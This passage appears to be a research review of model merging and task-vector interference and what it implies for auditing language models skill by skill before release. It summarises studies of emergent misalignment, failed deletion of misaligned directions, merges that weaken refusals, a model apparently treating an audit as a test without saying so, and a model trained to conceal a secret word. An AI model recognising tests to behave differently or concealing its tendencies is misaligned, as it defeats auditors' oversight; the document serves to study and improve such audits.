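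### Forecasts for pairs that did not exist yet

Zhu and colleagues then added two tasks, summarisation and translation from English to French. Before training these models, they predicted high ratios for new tasks paired with safety or instruction following, middling ratios for those paired with code, and low ratios for those paired with mathematics. They expected the pair of two new tasks to score above the low group. They would count the forecast as successful if at least 75% of the comparisons between high and low pairs matched the predicted order.

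| Pair | Forecast | Average ratio over six types of prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety + translation | High | 16.6 |
| Summarisation + translation | Above low | 12.2 |
| Code + summarisation | Middle | 11.1 |
| Instructions + summarisation | High | 11.0 |
| Instructions + translation | High | 10.4 |
| Safety + summarisation | High | 9.4 |
| Mathematics + summarisation | Low | 8.5 |
| Code + translation | Middle | 7.1 |
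| Mathematics + translation | Low | 6.1 |

Comparing each of the four high pairs with each of the two low pairs gives eight comparisons. All eight were right, though the closest had a margin of less than a point. Summarisation prompts produced much larger ratios than the others, but all eight comparisons stay right if the averages leave out both summarisation and translation prompts.

The eight comparisons are not independent, because they share models. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked how many other assignments of the same labels would have done as well. Two "high" labels, one "middle" and one "low" can be assigned to the four older tasks in 12 ways, and only the assignment they had chosen got all eight comparisons right. This gives p = 1/12, or 0.083, which is the smallest value the design allows, so even a perfect forecast couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

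The forecast predicted the finer ordering less well. High pairs beat middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons, and the rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.57. The forecast was right in every high–low comparison on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but in only half of those on code prompts and three of eight on mathematics prompts.

This is a real forecast, but a modest one. The tested part is a single rule, that mathematics interferes less with the task it is merged with than safety or instruction following does. The researchers took this rule from the behaviour of earlier merges rather than from the new vectors.

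### The same prompts in another format

Zhu and colleagues next took 60 prompts from public coding benchmarks and presented them in three formats:

| Format | Contrast (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | +6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Template used in fine-tuning | +0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| The model's own chat template, not used in fine-tuning | +12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

They had predicted that the contrast would also collapse in the chat template, but it grew. So the important factor is whether the fine-tuning used the template, not whether the prompt looks like a chat.

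*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion study, traces the collapse to the ratio's denominator. The training template brings out what the models learned in fine-tuning, so the merged model moves about 13 times as far from the starting model (0.32 instead of 0.025), but the interaction doesn't shrink. For example, an interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the smaller movement but only 0.6% of the larger one.

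Zhu and colleagues say the template hides interference. That is fair if the concern is side effects, because the interaction changes the output at least as much as before. But relative to the intended effect of fine-tuning, the two vectors are close to additive in this format. The effect also depends on the number of tasks. When Zhu and colleagues merged six vectors instead of two, the ratio in the training template rose from 0.3% to 82%.

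Tests of whether the models' programs ran correctly were inconclusive. The researchers calculated each pair's interaction in pass rates as merged − A − B + starting model, then compared the absolute values for the two pairs. The difference was +4.1 points on one benchmark (interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 points on the other (interval −2.7 to 2.4). The first interval includes both no difference and a large one.

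The ratio also covers only the first token of each answer. Over whole reference answers to public prompts, the contrast was +3.7 points for code and +1.9 for mathematics, so the near-zero result for mathematics comes partly from measuring only first tokens. With only three seeds, a simple sign test gives p = 0.125 even when all three agree.

### An additive merge can still fail

The companion study shows that a merge can be additive and still fail. Zhu measured the interaction inside the network as the activations with both vectors, minus the activations with each vector alone, plus the activations of the starting model. In merges whose performance had collapsed, Zhu subtracted this interaction from the activations, which set them to the values in the no-interaction forecast. This recovered none of the lost performance in the 1.5B model and at most 4% of it in a 7B model. The vectors' separate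 effects had caused the collapse, so it would have happened even in a perfectly additive merge.

The ratio also doesn't help in choosing a merging method. Zhu compared four methods, including task arithmetic and TIES, in merges that had collapsed. Measured against the same forecast, the methods' ratios differed by less than two percentage points, although their scores for behaviour differed enormously. The distance between the merged model's hidden states and the specialists' did rank the methods correctly.

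A low ratio therefore means that the merged model will behave roughly as the sum of the separate effects predicts. It doesn't mean that the model will do either task well, and it is even weaker evidence about a task that needs both. Zhu and colleagues gave the merged models prompts for one kind of task at a time, with no composites.

### What the weights can predict

Computing the ratio requires building and running the merged models. A forecast from the task vectors alone would take less compute, but the two obvious measures, the angle between two vectors and the number of weights they change in opposite directions, did not predict interactions well. Zhu and colleagues found that such measures failed on new pairs. In the companion study, the cosine between two vectors had a correlation of only 0.25 with the interaction ratios of nine held-out pairs. The total size of the interaction inside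 the network had a correlation of about 0.65, but measuring it also requires running the merged model.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, reached a similar conclusion about adapters, small sets of added weights that each hold knowledge of one subject. They compared plain averaging with a method that averages the adapters' directions and sizes separately. If clashing directions caused interference, the second method should have helped, but the results were almost identical, and the angles between adapters predicted performance poorly. This is weak evidence, because the merged models answered only about 0.5% of questions correctly with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral, which left little room for one method to do worse than another.

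*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from merging eight language specialists at a time. Performance on some tasks fell sharply under all five merging methods. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on a small pronoun task fell from 79% to between 17% and 44%. These losses correlated strongly with differences between the specialists' hidden states, which fits Zhu's result, but only weakly with four measures of conflict between weights, including opposite signs and cosine similarity.

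One measure based on weights did much better, but it depends on how large the changes are as well as how much they disagree. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, calculate the variance of the specialists' changes at each weight. If two specialists change a weight by +0.6 and −0.4, the average change is +0.1 and the variance is 0.25. Their score is then

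score = c × √(average variance / number of specialists)

where c is the factor by which they scale the averaged change. They set a threshold using nine merges, then forecast whether 14 others would fall far below the starting model on general benchmarks. Twelve forecasts were right.

Always forecasting "harmless" would have been right for nine of the 14 merges. Using the score added three correct warnings and no false alarms. Two of the warnings were for merges of a code model with a mathematics or reasoning model, much like merges used to set the threshold. The third, for a merge of a Japanese and a biomedical specialist, was a better test. The researchers trained the two models until the pair's score crossed the threshold, and the merge collapsed as forecast, from 56.1% to 35.8%.

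The score missed two merges whose performance fell by about 30 points. One combined a code model with its own instruction-tuned version. Such closely related models would share most of their changes, which keeps the variance low however large the changes are. When Lee and colleagues looked back over 22 merges, the average squared size of the changes separated every collapse from every harmless merge, but variance didn't. The merges that collapsed also tended to have less conflict in sign, the opposite of what one would expect if conflict caused collapse. Collapse thus seems to depend more on how far a merge moves the model than on whether the vectors disagree. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately removed most of this difference in size by rescaling their vectors.

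Predicting moderate differences between merges is harder. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sum of 28 measures to rank 190 pairs of image classifiers by their accuracy after merging. They fitted the weights without one task, then tested the sum on pairs that included it. Its average correlation with merged accuracy was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the model and merging method. The most useful measures compared the specialists' gradients, which requires a few labelled examples from each task. Dropping these measures lowered the correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for dropping the angles, lengths and distances of the task vectors. The best predictors also differed between merging methods.

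Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that success depends on the partner and the method. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, argue that it depends mostly on the individual update. They trained 639 adapters, each to correct one wrong answer by Llama-3.2-3B, and merged each one repeatedly with random others. Corrections survived more often when the original model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its top answer. The most robust corrections survived whichever adapters they were merged with. Survival had almost no correlation with the size of the weight changes, although in a second collection of adapters, the group that merged worst had the largest changes.

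The forecasts by Zhu and colleagues partly support both views. Their rule gave each older task one label, regardless of which new task it was paired with, and got the broad order right. But replacing summarisation with translation lowered the ratio for mathematics, code and instruction following and raised it by seven points for safety, a difference that one fixed label per task could not have predicted.

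All these forecasts concern how additive a merge is or how well it keeps old skills. *LoRA Soups* merged task formats, and only some of the merges worked on new formats. To test whether the same measures can predict which ones work, a researcher could calculate the interaction ratio, the size of the changes and the gradient measures for each pair, then forecast which merges will handle the new formats before running them.

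## What this means for checking a model's capabilities one at a time

Forecasts about combined skills matter most to people who have to check a model before release. They usually test one capability at a time, such as coding, chemistry or refusing harmful requests, because nobody can test every combination. If every part passes, it is tempting to conclude that the whole model is safe. That conclusion depends on four premises:

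1. The list of parts includes everything that matters.
2. The auditor has located or measured each part correctly.
3. The behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts.
4. The model behaves in use as it does in the tests.

### Where the premises are weak

A list of parts can easily be incomplete. Csordás and colleagues fitted a mask without commands like "jump twice", and the mask left out weights that the model needed for those commands. Sheng and Fu's model hardly used some components for single rules but needed them for composite proofs.

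It is also hard to be sure each part is the right one. Searches can return many different circuits for the same task, very different tasks can share components that almost everything depends on, and a function vector can pass the usual checks while representing the wrong task.

Most of the other cases concern what happens when parts are combined. String-editing circuits lost abilities when Mondorf and colleagues joined them. The accuracy of the merged phoneme circuits depended on the order of merging. Fine-tuned Pythia models did well on each step of two-step arithmetic but much worse on the two together. Models often recall each of two facts but fail to combine them. A sum of function vectors can't represent the order of two steps. Merging fine-tuned models usually weakened their skills, although one merge of a mathematics model and a coding model improved more than expected from the two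 models' separate gains.

The last premise, that tests match use, fails if behaviour depends on the prompt's format, as the interaction between task vectors did. It also fails if a model can recognise a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions sometimes indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test when it didn't mention this in its output.

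### When a capability counts as gone

A model may also keep a capability after a developer finds and deletes the circuit for it, even if the model then fails the task, which is the usual evidence that the capability is gone. The deletion may have damaged something more general, such as the ability to answer in the right format, or blocked one route and left another that the test prompts don't use. In GPT-2 small, deleting one perfect name-completion circuit cut accuracy to about chance, although over 90% of the edges in a second perfect circuit remained.

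*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how a deletion can fail. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. To find the source, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Adding these directions to the original model's activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

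Nadaf then deleted the directions from the weights that write to the residual stream, and added them back to the activations in increasing amounts. Reviving the tendency took the same amount as in an unedited model, but it should have taken more if the deletion had removed the tendency. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the space that the edit was meant to clear. Two other edits also failed. All three converted activation directions into weight changes in the same way, so a different conversion might work better.

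Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning was much more effective. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when Nadaf blocked random directions instead. But blocking them in a model that was already misaligned removed only about a third of the misalignment. A tendency may therefore need certain directions in order to form and depend on them much less afterwards. (The successful intervention also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so it may have removed more than the broad tendency.)

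The claim that a capability has gone would be much more convincing with all of the following evidence:

- The model fails in many formats, and on composite tasks that need the capability, as badly as a model that never learned it.
- Deleting a random set of components of the same size doesn't cause the failure.
- The model's other abilities survive.
- A new search of the remaining network finds no other circuit for the task.
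- Restoring the capability takes about as much retraining as teaching it to a model that never had it.

A developer who has shown only that the model fails on the original prompts can claim only that the deletion suppresses the capability on those prompts. Subtracting a task vector raises the same difficulty. Song and Zheng report that strong subtraction often damages fluency and other tasks, while weak subtraction may leave the unwanted behaviour in place.

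### Merging models that passed their own tests

Merged models are a good test of auditing a model part by part because developers can check each model before merging them. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. This is a serious problem in practice, but checking the models separately could have caught it because one of them was already misaligned.

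Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, studied a harder case, in which both ingredients were good at their own safety task. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful prompts written to get around refusals. They then merged the two with equal weights (results in %):

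| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The merged model still refused, but its grading accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so conflicting directions don't explain the loss. Choudhary and colleagues attribute it to size, because the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the grading vector in every layer. When they cut the refusal training data from about 262,000 examples to 9,000, the refusal vector shrank, but grading accuracy stayed at or below 10.5% with three of the four merging methods. With the fourth, it rose to 20.0%, but refusal fell to 29.2%.

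The merged models still needed 49 to 65% of the attention heads that the grading specialist had used, but the weights inside those heads no longer did the grading. An auditor who found so many of the same heads in place could easily have concluded that the merged models could still grade.

The effect of merging also depends on the starting model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three starting models and two added skills, one of them ordinary mathematics. They measured how often each model complied with the same 400 harmful requests. Adding mathematics lowered this rate from 20% to as low as 9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 17% to 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, although most of the improvement came from scoring errors. In Mistral-7B, it raised the rate from 48% to more than 50%. Testing the mathematics skill only on Qwen and Llama would have made it look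 harmless.

Low scores on the fixed requests also did little to predict how the models would behave under more demanding tests. When Ma and colleagues adapted the requests to each model, the mathematics merges of Qwen complied 28 to 38% of the time, and those of Llama at most 12%. The starting version of Qwen complied even more often, at 48%, so the weakness was there before merging. It would be a mistake to assume that the models will be used under the same conditions as in the tests.

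Merging can also make a model safer. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged only selected layers of fine-tuned models with safer versions. For a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned for mathematics, this made it less harmful than the original model and slightly improved its mathematics. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety.

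Two measures of safety can give different results for the same model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. As the share of base weights rose, safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) found a clearer pattern for emergent misalignment. Merging a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice kept 83 to 96% of the broad misalignment that both had. An equal merge with a harmless partner kept about 1%. The narrow behaviour faded more slowly as the harmless partner's share grew. With that partner at 40% of the mix, one model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. A clean result on general questions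 is therefore weak evidence that the specific harm has gone, and an auditor should test for both broad misalignment and the specific harm.

### Training on everything together

Training one model on several datasets at once can also give a different result from training separate models and merging them. Zhou and Rodolà show this with activation oracles, models that read another model's activations and answer questions about them. One oracle was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. The test task, which none of them had trained on, was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

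The jointly trained oracle found 23.7% of the secret words. Neither specialist found more than 9.5%, so even adding their scores would predict at most 19%. The merges found between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill, measured above chance, but only 53% of its ability to find secret words.

The weights help to explain why. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the combination of the two specialists' weight changes that came closest to the joint model's change:

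joint change ≈ α × (classification change) + β × (question-answering change)

In Qwen3-8B, the combination with the best α and β accounted for only 37% of the joint change, measured by squared size. With only the remaining part added, the original model found no secret words. But gradually adding that part to the best combination raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. An auditor who tested the remaining part by itself would have scored it at zero and might have ruled it out.

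Nadaf made a similar comparison for misalignment, with weaker results. One model trained on a mixture of bad data from four domains: code, medicine, finance and sport. Four others each trained on one domain, with the same amount of data from that domain as in the mixture, and Nadaf added their weight changes together without further training. The main measure was the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

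| Model | Rise in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Trained on all four bad datasets together | 128.2 |
| Four single-domain changes added together | 115.6 |
| Trained on four harmless datasets together | 115.2 |

Joint training on bad data added about 12.6 nats to what the merge produced. That is reliably above zero, but it is only a tenth of the total and below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for an important difference. The sign of the difference also depends on the measure, because training raised the probability of well-aligned answers too. When Nadaf subtracted that rise, the merge was 9.2 nats higher.

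The four-domain model's written answers were rated misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model trained on just code and finance reached 41.0%. The secret-word experiment is therefore much better evidence that joint training can produce something that merging cannot. But joint training doesn't always do better, since merging beat it in Prabhakar and colleagues' test on mathematics problems that needed code.

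### Complete accounts of a model

An auditor wouldn't have to guess the list of parts if researchers could break a whole model into understandable components and explain how they interact. Producing such an account was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that this has proved difficult and that the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. The team already uses tools that translate activations into text for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

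Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an image model from the field's early years, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, whereas in newer designs 99 to 100% of them do. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models in general, it would make parts much easier to identify. But predicting a combination also requires knowing how the neurons' effects add up or cancel, which a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't provide.

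### How many combinations there are

Without a complete account, an auditor has to test combinations of skills directly, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to test.

Random sampling makes this manageable for some purposes. Suppose an auditor tests 300 random pairs and finds no surprises. If a share p of all pairs were surprising, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 0.05 when p = 0.0099, so the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of pairs are surprising. Nearly 50 pairs could still be surprising. If 300 random triples gave the same result, about 1,600 triples could still be surprising.

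The limit applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled from. If every pair was equally likely to be selected, the result doesn't account for how often users ask for each one. The limit also gives little protection against rare combinations. If exactly five of the 4,950 pairs were dangerous, a sample of 300 would miss all five 73% of the time. The limit also doesn't apply to people who choose a combination because it is dangerous, since they aren't choosing at random.

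The auditor also has to define a surprise in advance, for example as a score more than ten percentage points from the product of the two skills' separate accuracies. With 100 questions per pair and an expected score of 72%, chance alone would produce a gap that large for about 1.9% of pairs, or roughly six in a sample of 300. The auditor should therefore retest every apparent surprise on new questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a scan of a dead salmon that gave a false positive because the analysis didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. Tests can also miss real surprises. If they detect only 80%, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

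### Choosing what to test first

The best argument for testing parts is that the results can show which pairs to test first. Suppose 50 of the 4,950 pairs are surprising, and a ranking based on the parts puts 30 of them in its top 500. Testing those 500 would find 30 surprising pairs, whereas testing 500 random pairs would find about five. The ranking would be very useful even though it missed 20 surprising pairs and 470 of its top 500 were not surprising.

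Zhu and colleagues' forecasts of interference and Lee and colleagues' warnings of collapse could help rank merges in this way. Ma and colleagues propose a safety measure. They compare a model with a version that has lost its refusals, take the main directions of the difference in weights, and calculate how much of a new task vector lies along them. Before any merging, this distinguished between task vectors that remove refusals and task vectors for ordinary skills. However, it detects only changes that resemble the one used to build it, and it misses weaknesses that the starting model already has. Ma and colleagues recommend using it to decide which models to test first, not to replace testing.

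A forecast can also be accurate for an unhelpful reason. Nadaf found that the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code predicted how much the model's answers to different questions would later shift (a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). But most of the correlation arose because some questions' answers were easier to shift than others, and fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material shifted the answers too. The measure could help an auditor choose which questions to monitor, but it would be much less useful for deciding which dataset is dangerous.

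The pairs at the top of a ranking are not a random sample, so finding no problems among them doesn't support the 1% limit. An auditor needs a ranked set to find problems efficiently and a random set to estimate how many problems the ranking misses.

### Joining the three kinds of test

A sensible audit would start with the 100 separate skills, testing each in several prompt formats, with and without written reasoning. The auditor would then record a forecast for every pair before testing any. When a task needs both skills, the product of their accuracies is a good default forecast, and measures based on circuits or weights are worth adding only if they have improved on that default before. For a dangerous task, a score above the forecast is more worrying than one below it.

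In the next stage, the auditor would test, say, the 500 highest-ranked pairs, 300 random pairs and some triples. If retesting confirmed three surprises among the random pairs, the upper limit on the share of surprising pairs would rise from 1% to about 2.6%. The auditor could then use circuits to investigate the causes and look for similar pairs.

Neither stage would find a skill that is missing from the list, so the audit also needs long, realistic tasks in which nobody specifies which skills to use. Tools that read activations can help here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in a benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better when given text descriptions of its activations than agents without them. The researchers also checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods, which is important because a plausible description of an activation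 can be wrong.

The tests have to cover the exact weights the developer plans to release, including any merged or fine-tuned after the first round of checks. Choudhary and colleagues' grading specialist was right 77% of the time before the merge, but a report written then would have described the unmerged model, which nobody was going to use.
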